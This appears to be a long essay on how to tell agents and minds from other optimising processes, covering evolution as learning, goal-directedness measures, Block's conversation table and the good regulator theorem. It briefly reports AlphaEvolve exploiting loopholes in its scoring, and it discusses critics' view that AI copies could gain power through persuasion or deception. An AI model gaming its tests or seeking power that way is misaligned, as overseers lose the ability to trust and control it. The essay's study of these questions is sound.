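Watson and Szathmáry (2016) write in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that the usual contrast between unintelligent evolution and intelligent learning is too sharp. Learning theory explains how small adjustments can store knowledge from past experience, which then directs later behaviour. They argue that new results formally link evolution to the same principles, which might explain how it produces such apparently intelligent designs.

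*Intelligent design without a creator?* (Watson, 2017) uses the example of an animal's legs. If each pair of legs needs a separate mutation to become longer, animals evolving to be taller may be lopsided and worse off along the way. If the genes connect the two pairs, a single mutation can lengthen all the legs. Past selection can establish such connections, which make later changes in height easier. Genes that regulate one another form a network, and Watson says that selection adjusts its connections in the direction that increases fitness, just as training adjusts a neural network in the direction that increases reward.

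Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested how far this goes with simulated organisms, each with a network of genes that turned an embryonic pattern into an adult one. The targets resembled insects made from four parts, such as antennae or forewings, each present or absent. From a family of eight insects, the researchers picked three and rewarded organisms for resembling one of them at a time, switching targets at regular intervals. They then fed random embryonic patterns to the evolved networks to see which adult patterns developed.

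When the target changed every two generations, the networks settled on a compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, they learned only the first. When it changed every 40,000, they could produce all three. They could also produce three other members of the family that had never been targets, though less readily.

Without further pressure, however, the networks came to fit the old targets too closely. They got better at producing the rest of the family at first, then got worse. Machine learning researchers call this over-fitting, and one remedy is to penalise complexity. Kouvaris and colleagues did the equivalent by penalising each connection between genes. The networks then produced all eight insects, including five that selection had never favoured. When the penalty was too high, they learned nothing.

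The stones example shows how much this kind of learning can shorten a search. Suppose past stacks have given us the habit of taking the bottom five stones from one bag, where the heavy ones are, and the top five from another. That leaves 5! × 5! = 14,400 possible orders instead of 3,628,800, so random stacking succeeds about 250 times sooner. Testing one stone at a time takes 20 tests instead of 32.5. The habit contains no prediction about any particular stack, and it would be useless if someone mixed up the bags. Likewise, the networks could produce new insects because they had the same parts as the old ones.

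Supporters of the comparison between evolution and learning differ over how much it implies. The University of Southampton, where Watson works, says it implies that evolution has the potential to anticipate, while Watson writes that evolution solves new problems "without looking ahead". *Evolutionary Connectionism* calls the link much more than a superficial analogy, because selection on the connections between genes is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning. *Simplification, innateness, and the absorption of meaning from context* (2016) also connects evolution with learning, but holds that this requires non-accidental mutations. That would depart further from standard theory than Watson's account, which needs only random variation and selection.

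*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) goes further, describing adaptation without natural selection. In a network whose connections give way slightly under stress, occasional disturbances can be enough for the network to store patterns and solve difficult problems. In some cases, the role of selection might then be to preserve adaptations that arose this way. Such networks could exist in cells and ecosystems, but showing that they meet the basic conditions falls far short of showing that any particular organ arose this way.

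If intelligence is efficiency across many domains, Watson and Szathmáry are right that it comes in degrees and that evolution can acquire some intelligence. A lineage with well-organised genes wastes fewer trials. But every trial is still an organism that has to live or die, whereas an architect can reject a bad design for a house before anyone builds it.

### The same end by different means

Michael Levin, the biologist who helped devise the K measure of search efficiency, also thinks intelligence is a matter of degree. He uses the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same end by different means. James observed in 1890 that iron filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card placed in between and never go around it, whereas Romeo soon finds a way over a wall built between him and Juliet.

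James's test excludes the marble that troubled Nagel, since a small ridge in the bowl will stop it for good. Some living tissues do better on the test. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin studied tadpoles whose jaws, eyes and other facial structures were in the wrong places. As the tadpoles grew, many of these structures moved to roughly normal positions by routes they never take in normal tadpoles. Levin thinks the cells are solving a problem, with an ability between a thermostat's and a person's.

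Natural selection also partly passes the test. Eyes have evolved many times from different starting points, and some of the Avida programs reached EQU through harmful mutations. But selection gets past harmful mutations by luck, whereas Romeo climbs the wall because he expects Juliet to be on the other side.

A process can also reach one end by many routes without being able to reach many ends. The tadpole's tissues can take different routes, but they only build a frog. Levin can reply that the end is adjustable. His laboratory has altered the electrical signals between a flatworm's cells so that it regrows two heads, and its pieces keep growing two heads when they are cut again. This shows that the tissue can work towards more than one form, but the experimenters were the ones who wanted two heads and worked out how to get them.

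### A language model that proposes mutations

Gray suggested that something had led variation along beneficial lines. Biologists have not found this in nature, but engineers have built it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by a form of evolution in which a language model supplies the mutations. A person provides a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. The system then repeats these steps:

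1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to the language model.
2. The model proposes changes to the code.
3. The system runs the new program and scores it with the test.
4. Promising programs go into a store, from which later rounds draw.

One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needed 49.

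A random change to a program usually breaks it. The language model has learned from a lot of human code, so its changes usually make some sense and fewer trials are wasted. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with a weaker model, used millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands. In September 2025, Sakana AI reported that its similar system, ShinkaEvolve, had found a record-breaking way to pack circles into a square using only 150 proposals. These systems worked on different problems, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the drop in proposals is very large.

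Selection still contributed to AlphaEvolve's results. When the DeepMind team removed it by showing the model the same starting program every time, the results got worse. They also got worse when the team used only a smaller language model. The model's predictions about what might work are imperfect, and running the programs catches the errors.

The test can also have errors. Later in 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues described using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and Tao warned that it was good at exploiting loopholes in the scoring. One problem asks for the largest sofa that can go round a corner in a corridor. To stop AlphaEvolve from gaining points with a sofa that briefly passed through the wall, the team counted only the parts of the sofa they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time.

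*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems in which a slow, wasteful outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, trains and restrains a fast inner one that may be mistaken. In construction, for example, architects plan each house, and the market eventually closes firms whose houses fall down. So knowing that selection shaped something isn't enough to determine whether a mind also took part. We would also need to know where the variants that selection acted on came from.

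### The dispute over AI

Hanson's question has come up again in recent arguments about AI. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the property to worry about is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People have much the same brains as they did tens of thousands of years ago, but knowledge and technology now let them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that more capable AI can stay under human control if people limit how much power it gets. They recommend methods used in other kinds of engineering, such as fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs.

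The historical argument shows that power can grow a great deal without any change in the brain, but not that the brain made little difference. Chimpanzees have had sticks and stones for just as long and have not changed the climate, so something about human brains let people accumulate the knowledge in the first place. Limits on access work only against the moves that someone thought to block, and a system that is good in many domains is more likely to find another one, like the chess player who reaches for the plug. But finding a move doesn't help a system that has no means of making it. In their reply, "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to advance much faster, disputed, among other things, that control would be enough if an AI system's own aims conflicted with people's.

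In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person who had asked him for a definition pointed out that the most intelligent people in the world would then be the presidents of the most powerful countries. Patel concedes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He grants that such people are competent and clever, but says nobody who imagines a superintelligent AI has them in mind.

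Hanson made nearly this objection in 2008, and it succeeds against Patel's definition because that definition leaves out resources. A president's authority is a resource, and Patel says as much in explaining that a president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. But presidents had to acquire that authority, so their rise to office may still be evidence of unusual skill.

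This evidence is weaker than it looks. If about a million people enter a knockout coin-flipping tournament, someone has to win twenty rounds in a row, which scores 20 bits without any skill. Politics does reward skill, but every country will have a leader whether or not anyone exceptional is available. One of Patel's readers made the opposite point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can strongly influence power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because charisma, ambition and a taste for risk also matter.

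Patel thinks intelligence has more effect on groups than on individuals. Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave, but a country with many people like him built an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with the success of nations. The national figures are open to dispute, since many rest on small or unrepresentative samples and good schools raise test scores. Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, not that a single AI will outthink everyone.

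In a reply to the copy of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argued that human groups need leaders because people differ in their abilities and goals, and that whoever can direct them gains power. An AI system, the reader wrote, could run as thousands of nearly identical copies with the same aims, limited only by the available computers. It might also combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, which hardly any human does. Another reader concluded that a single AI is already a collective, so Patel's emphasis on groups is not reassuring.

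Copying would make it much easier to get a group to cooperate. It would not by itself give the copies legal authority, money or machinery, and the computers they run on belong to someone. Patel's critics expect a capable enough group to acquire these things by trade, persuasion or deception. Patel's argument suggests that the group would depend for a long time on people who agree to cooperate with it, as every ruler has.

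## Telling an agent from other optimising processes

In arguing about AI systems that pursue goals, Patel and his critics assume that we can tell a system with goals from one that merely produces results. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and four cases help to compare them. Water running downhill collects in the valley, a bottle cap keeps a drink in its bottle, a growing tree gets its leaves into the light, and a person building a house ends up with a house. All four produce their results regularly, but most people would call only the builder an agent. Some might hesitate over the tree.

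### Bottle caps and livers

Suppose we say a system optimises for a result if there is much more of that result than there would be if the system were missing or did something random. All four cases then count as optimising. Without the cap, for example, the drink would spill or evaporate.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan rejects this kind of definition in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). He says a bottle cap is only a rigid object, designed by something that wanted to keep water in a bottle. He admits this example isn't entirely compelling, because Yudkowsky's definition excludes anything we can describe more simply without mentioning a goal. So he adds the example of his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe, and which would count as optimising his bank balance under this definition. He would earn nothing without it, and it is hard to think of anything else a liver could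 do that would leave him richer.

One reader suggested saying only that bottle caps and livers are downstream from an optimiser. Filan replied that natural selection would then be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns.

The definition can also exclude things that should count. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In his example, a builder puts up a wall while a colleague stands by, ready to build the same wall if she stops. The wall would have gone up without her, but she is still trying to build it.

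Filan thinks a better definition should refer to what happens inside a system. He worries that programmers might train a neural network to choose actions without realising that it has started running its own search for something that only happened to match what they rewarded. They would be safer if they could discover this by inspecting the network before running it. In a later review of his post, he said he knew of no definition that made this possible.

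*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) uses the bottle cap to argue that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its inputs and outputs. A planning program is an optimiser because it searches through possible plans and picks those that score well. By this standard, a builder who compares designs is also an optimiser. The water and the cap are not, and neither is the tree, which doesn't consider other shapes it might grow into. Natural selection arguably is an optimiser, as a search through variants, so checking for a search doesn't distinguish it from a builder.

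### Recovering from disturbance

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without referring to a separate optimiser. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it.

Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly adjusts x to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone changes x to 5 while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Some starting numbers fall outside the basin, although Flint says that any will do. With the step size in the essay, a guess of −1 leads to −1.41421, and a guess of 25 makes the numbers grow without limit.

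Flint applies the definition to building by imagining a crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall during the night, the crew replaces it the next day. Only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of those materials match the blueprint, so this is an optimising system. A tree is one too, since it keeps growing after losing branches, and many species sprout again even from a stump.

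The bottle cap fails the test because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, and a drop that gets out has no tendency to go back. Like Flint's ball in a valley, water running downhill passes because it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and splashing it about does not change this.

Flint counts the ball as an optimising system because he thinks optimisation comes in degrees. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with more kinds of disturbance. For example, the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. The robot also adds weaknesses, since a tiny change to its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

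That kind of change suggests a better way to pick out agents, by how small a change would send the system towards a different target. Flint calls this retargetability. A builder needs only a new drawing. We would have to alter the genes in all of a tree's cells to change the shape of its leaves, and we would have to dig to send water elsewhere. But a breeder can redirect selection just by choosing different pigeons, so retargetability doesn't separate selection from a builder either.

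Flint thinks there is often no answer to which part of a system does the optimising. It makes little sense to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, and he says the same about asking which part of a tree is doing the optimising. That seems right for trees, but on a building site we usually do want an answer, for example so that we know whom to pay.

A reviewer of the essay proposed that "agency = optimization + learning", so an agent must be able to steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer pointed out that, without this requirement, runaway global warming would count as optimising for heat. *Defining optimization* raises a problem like the one Nagel had with marbles, since most definitions include every system that settles into a stable state.

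*A Matter of Time* (2026) also holds that recovering from disturbance isn't enough for agency, and that an agent must adjust how it deals with its surroundings in light of what hasn't happened yet. A builder does this when she orders roof tiles before the walls are up. Trees are harder to classify. Many shed their leaves before the hard frosts, but they do so partly in response to shortening days, which also prompt the snowshoe hare to grow its white winter coat.

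### The intentional stance

Dennett approached the problem by asking how we can best predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

The physical stance works well for water. The design stance is enough for a bottle cap, since we don't need to know anything about plastics to expect it to keep the drink in. For the builder, the intentional stance is by far the most useful. If we know that she wants to finish before winter and believes that frost ruins fresh mortar, we can predict that she will hurry with the walls in October, which nobody could work out from the positions of her atoms.

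Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an agent by a goal that it usually acts to achieve. If we start by giving the two kinds of description equal probability, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals. D is the probability of the same actions if the system is a device, averaged over the possible rules. The averages can give simpler descriptions more weight.

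A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, is much simpler to describe as an agent. It plays well even without searching ahead, and describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

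Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still allowed about 280 trillion different fixed rules. As an agent, it had one of four goals, each of which was to reach a particular balloon. The odds below follow from the probabilities they reported:

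| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Followed the walls | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned towards the green one | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
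| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

An inefficient agent can therefore still look like an agent. But the result for the triangle that changed direction depends on letting agents switch goals. If each agent had to keep one goal throughout, the odds would favour the device description by about a trillion to one. The method also has only these two descriptions to choose from, so it gives the random triangle a 92 per cent probability of being a device, even though neither description fits it well.

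By this method, the water and the cap are devices and the builder is an agent. The tree is probably close to the thermostat, because the goal "it grows towards the light" and the rule "cells on the shaded side grow longer" are both simple.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. It criticises definitions that consider only actual behaviour, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by what it does, the rock looks perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

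The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse goes the way it chooses three-quarters of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), compared with 30 per cent if it chooses left. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, it should choose left. By this definition, a mouse that learns to do so is an agent, while one that always chooses right is not.

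We can run the same test on a builder and on falling stones:

1. A builder puts a wall on the west side of a hut to keep off the west wind. At another hut, a rockfall happens to leave a heap of stones on the west side, which gives just as much shelter.
2. Suppose the wind starts coming from the north, and the builder knows it. She puts her next wall on the north side. The next rockfall lands in the west again.
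3. Now suppose the owner insulates the hut so well that no wall makes any difference to the people inside. The builder stops taking the wind into account.

The third step checks why she moved the wall. If she had kept following the wind after walls stopped mattering, the wind would have been triggering her behaviour. Since she stopped, she must have been building the wall for shelter. Kenton and colleagues use tests like this to distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values only as a means.

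To test whether a process responds to its effects, we have to change those effects. If we tilted the slope, the stones would land somewhere else because the tilt affects how they fall. That would not show that they respond to what their fall brings about. Similarly, digging a new channel changes the water's course, but the water flows the same way whether there is a mill or a village at the bottom.

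A tree mostly fails too. Plant shoots bend towards blue light but hardly at all towards red, though both help feed them. A seedling between a bright red lamp and a faint blue one would probably bend towards the blue, even if the red would feed it better.

Kenton and colleagues find that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that made it. If a heater started cooling the room, the thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have made a different thermostat. So the thermostat forms an agent together with its designers, but not alone. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), because the training process adapts but the finished program no longer does. That is less true of today's language models, which can start using a tool differently after reading that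 it has changed, without retraining.

Natural selection does surprisingly well on this test. When soot darkened the tree trunks of industrial England, birds could no longer easily see dark peppered moths, and dark moths came to outnumber pale ones. After the air became cleaner, pale moths became the majority again. The population changed because the effect of being dark had changed. If no birds had hunted the moths, the soot would probably have made little difference. So the population passes the test even though an adult moth cannot change colour. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure correctly identifies agents assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best available option. Selection often doesn't produce the best option, so the proof doesn't cover it, but selection clearly adapts to the effects of what it produces.

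The builder can move her wall as soon as someone tells her about the wind, whereas the moth population became darker only because birds kept eating pale moths. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* also separates prediction from selection, but adds that many systems mix the two and that selection originally produced everything that predicts.

The procedure also has trouble counting agents. If a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, it counts them as one agent. It would presumably do the same with two builders who cared only about finishing the same house.

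### A score for goal-directedness

The causal test gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has the goal than by guessing at random:

MEG = max E[ Σ (log q(D) − log(1/n)) ]

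The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each one, D is the option it chose, n is the number of options, and q(D) is the probability we would assign to that choice if we assumed the system had the goal. E is the average over what the system actually does. The "max" means we try every level of skill and keep the one that predicts best, because we don't know how good the system is at pursuing its goal.

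For a single decision, the predicted probability of each option is proportional to e^(β × U), where U is the option's expected utility and β is the level of skill. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain to be chosen. This is the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success, so the prediction assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.

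Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the average of log q is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69. The mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and so would a mouse that always ran away from it, because the score measures how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident.

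Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for anything the system cannot affect. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell towards zero as they made an agent's moves more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, because success was then weaker evidence that the agent was trying.

They warn that the score depends heavily on which goals we consider. Any system that always responds to a given situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Water that always takes the lower of two channels would score highly for the goal of being low, if we listed the channels as its options. The cap has only one option, so it scores zero. The builder would score highly for the goal of having a house, as would a shoot that keeps bending towards a lamp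 for the goal of getting light.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the measure gives odd results. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random and optimal behaviour are then the same, so they suggest that the mouse might count as pursuing black holes. But the formula gives this case a score of zero, because when every option has the same utility, assuming the goal gives the same predictions as guessing at random.

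Their objection about identifying the goal seems more serious. A mouse heading for some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The builder may want the house or only her wages, and both explanations predict her behaviour equally well until the client can no longer pay her. They also point out that when two mice compete, each has to predict what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

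Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, combined a similar idea with an examination of the system's internal activity. They trained versions of a language model to learn either from every word fragment in a text or from only one or ten of them. The sparser training was a stand-in for pursuing a distant goal with few rewards along the way. A second program could tell the versions apart from their internal activity, even after training on different texts. This shows that the kind of training leaves a recognisable trace, but it is weak evidence that the trace is a goal.

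### Does agency depend on the observer?

Bohr noted that when a person holds a stick, we can treat the stick either as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use this example to argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame, by which they mean a set of choices made by whoever is measuring. They begin with four conditions for agency and argue that each depends on such a choice:

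- An agent has a boundary. But we could draw the builder's boundary to include her trowel, or even her whole firm.
- It is the source of its own actions. Whether the causal test finds a source depends on which variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues also say.
- It has a goal. But we could credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so we need some way to rule out silly goals.
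- It adapts. A thermostat changes what it does when the room gets cold, but it always follows the same rule, so we have to decide which kind of change counts.

The paper describes its argument as purely philosophical and leaves a formal proof for later work. The argument does show that we have to make choices before we can apply any of these tests. The paper also calls these choices arbitrary, but that doesn't follow. A model of the builder that left out the wind couldn't explain why she moved the wall, which is a good reason to include the wind.

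The choice of variables in a causal model can affect where the causal test finds a decision. Suppose a model includes the shape of bottle caps and how much bottles leak, but leaves out the engineers who design the caps. When bottles start leaking, the caps change, so the test may label the shape of the cap as a decision. The label is in the wrong place, but the test has detected real adaptation, because somebody was changing the caps to stop the leaks. Adding the engineers to the model would move the label to them, but it wouldn't make an existing cap change its shape.

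### Minds or useful descriptions

The definitions agree about the builder but not about the other cases:

| What the definition requires | Water | Bottle cap | Tree | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better result than without it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A search inside the system | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reaching its target despite disturbance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A goal describes it better than a rule | No | No | Borderline | Yes |
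| Acting differently if its actions had different effects | No | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| Choices that a goal helps to predict | Depends on the options listed | No | Yes | Yes |

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a model fits a system. Xu and Rivera read the intentional stance in a similar way, as denying any observer-independent truth about whether something is an agent. Dennett's own view was less extreme. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern can be real even if we have to take a particular stance to see it. If treating the builder as an agent lets us predict where she will be on Monday, then something about her makes that prediction work, whatever we think of her.

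An agent identified by its behaviour need not be a mind in the sense used here, which requires representing an outcome and using the representation to choose. Orseau and colleagues count AlphaGo's network as an agent because of how it plays, whether or not anything inside it represents winning. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, since behaviour then becomes the criterion for agency, and proposes examining the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding out what causes a system to act from predicting its behaviour using the intentional stance.

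Some recent definitions of agency refer to a system's internal workings. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), a software agent works out its course of action while it is running, so a robot that follows a preset path is not an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) emphasises intentions, which it treats as commitments that limit what an agent considers later. A builder who has decided on brick, for example, doesn't keep reconsidering timber. Both definitions fit the builder, but we still need a way to find out whether another system works like this.

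The timing of a change in a system's behaviour is a useful clue to whether it is an agent. Unlike the moth population, the builder can change her behaviour before anything has gone wrong. Acting early isn't enough by itself to show a mind, because the snowshoe hare also prepares for winter in advance, and its ancestors lived through many winters. It is harder to explain without a mind how a system could prepare correctly for something it has only heard about and that neither it nor its ancestors have ever met.

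## When success requires a model of the world inside

Even a mindless system could respond well to news of something it had never met if somebody had written down the right response beforehand. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations this way. Its programmers take every conversation that people could type in an hour and list those in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with that sentence and types its second line. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth.

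The philosopher Block was attacking the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. This view grew out of a test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typing to both. By "intelligent", Block meant able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than others. His machine would pass the test, but he said it had the intelligence of a toaster. If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers had thought of it and put it on the list.

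Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks brilliant until we learn how he does it. But Block thinks that if designers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own and not theirs, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'.

The list would be absurdly long. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

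(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Block also describes a branching version that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the sentences, this version still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. One more sentence from the judge multiplies the number of replies by 10¹⁵.

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. That is fair, but the size of the table matters a lot for systems that actually exist. A head-sized system that can talk sensibly for an hour about any topic is almost certainly not using Block's method. Someone could therefore define intelligence as replying sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. Block points out that this concedes his main claim, since the definition now depends on what happens inside. But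 it also suggests that we can infer something about the inside from behaviour together with a limit on size.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine is enough to show that it lacks intelligence, without appeal to its inner processes. Block had anticipated that a question about that morning's news might expose the machine, and suggested that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years.

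The table's entries also need an explanation. Block mentions that they could in principle arise by chance, but there are so many that nobody would accept that explanation. In his story, they come from programmers who thought of a good reply to everything. The machine therefore gets its direction from the programmers, as an arrow gets its direction from an archer. The example shows that the mind behind a sensible conversation need not be in the thing that is talking, but it doesn't show that such a conversation could happen without any mind.

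### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

According to *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant asked this question in a short post in 2019. He tentatively described an agent-like architecture as one that has a goal and a model of the world, and searches for an output that leads to the goal according to the model. In a longer version of the conjecture, if a program behaves like an agent, there must be such an architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

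Block's machine fits the conjecture because its programmers are part of its history. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table. One of those tables would converse brilliantly, but picking it out from the others might require an agent.

Including the history makes the conjecture more plausible but less informative. Some wasps repeat the same routine whenever they meet a particular stimulus. We could count the lives of their ancestors as the model and natural selection as the search. The conjecture would then be true of these wasps, but we would learn nothing from it about what is inside a wasp.

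Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, asks about the system itself. The structure Altair has in mind consists of a world model that improves as observations come in, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that picks the preferred result. The problem is to find out when reliably good performance implies this kind of structure. Altair suggests several conditions that might rule out tables and other shortcuts:

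- The system has to do well in many different environments. If they were all mazes without loops, keeping to the left-hand wall would always work.
- Its description cannot exceed a certain length. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, so it soon becomes too long.
- It has to keep doing well when somebody adds new environments, for which a finite table may have no rows.

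Suppose a builder learns one yes-or-no fact each day, such as whether there was frost. The rule "cover fresh mortar when there is frost" takes one line, but a table of what to do for every possible history needs 2³⁰ rows, or about a billion, for day 30 and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for day 300.

The limit on length can't be too strict, or even a real agent wouldn't fit. A short description doesn't prove planning either, because termites seem to build with a few short rules and no plan of the mound. So it must be mainly the variety of environments that separates planners from creatures with good habits. Altair led a team of six that worked on the problem in early 2024, but the project was too short to find a theorem. Several of the main terms, including the degree of agent structure, still lack a mathematical definition. Altair writes that a disproof would be as exciting as a proof.

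### Do good regulators have to be models?

An older theorem seems to answer the question already, at least judging by its title. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to the state of some system. The state and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by entropy:

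H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that, in some state of the system, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another.
2. It could reduce the entropy by choosing the action with the more common outcome more often, so it wasn't optimal after all.
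3. Therefore, in any given state, all the actions that an optimal regulator takes lead to the same outcome. We can keep one of these actions and drop the others without changing the results.
4. This leaves a rule that assigns exactly one action to each state.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions correspond to the system's states. This sense of "model" is much weaker than it sounds. For example, a house might have shutters on its west and north sides, with wind blowing rain against one side or the other each day. A caretaker who closes the shutter facing the wind keeps the house dry and counts as a model, but so does one who always closes both shutters and never checks the wind.

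A third caretaker closes both shutters on some days and only the necessary one on others. The house stays dry, but the caretaker doesn't follow a rule with one action per state, and so isn't a model in the theorem's sense. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases and say that optimal regulators which are not models are unnecessarily complex. A fourth caretaker always closes the wrong shutter, so the house gets wet every day. This caretaker is also optimal by the theorem's standard, because the outcome never varies.

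Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. They also noted that some animals respond to a disturbance before it causes an error. When a cow's skin senses an icy wind, the cow generates more heat before its blood cools. That is an improvement on a thermostat, which responds only after the room cools, but a reflex from the skin could do it without predicting anything.

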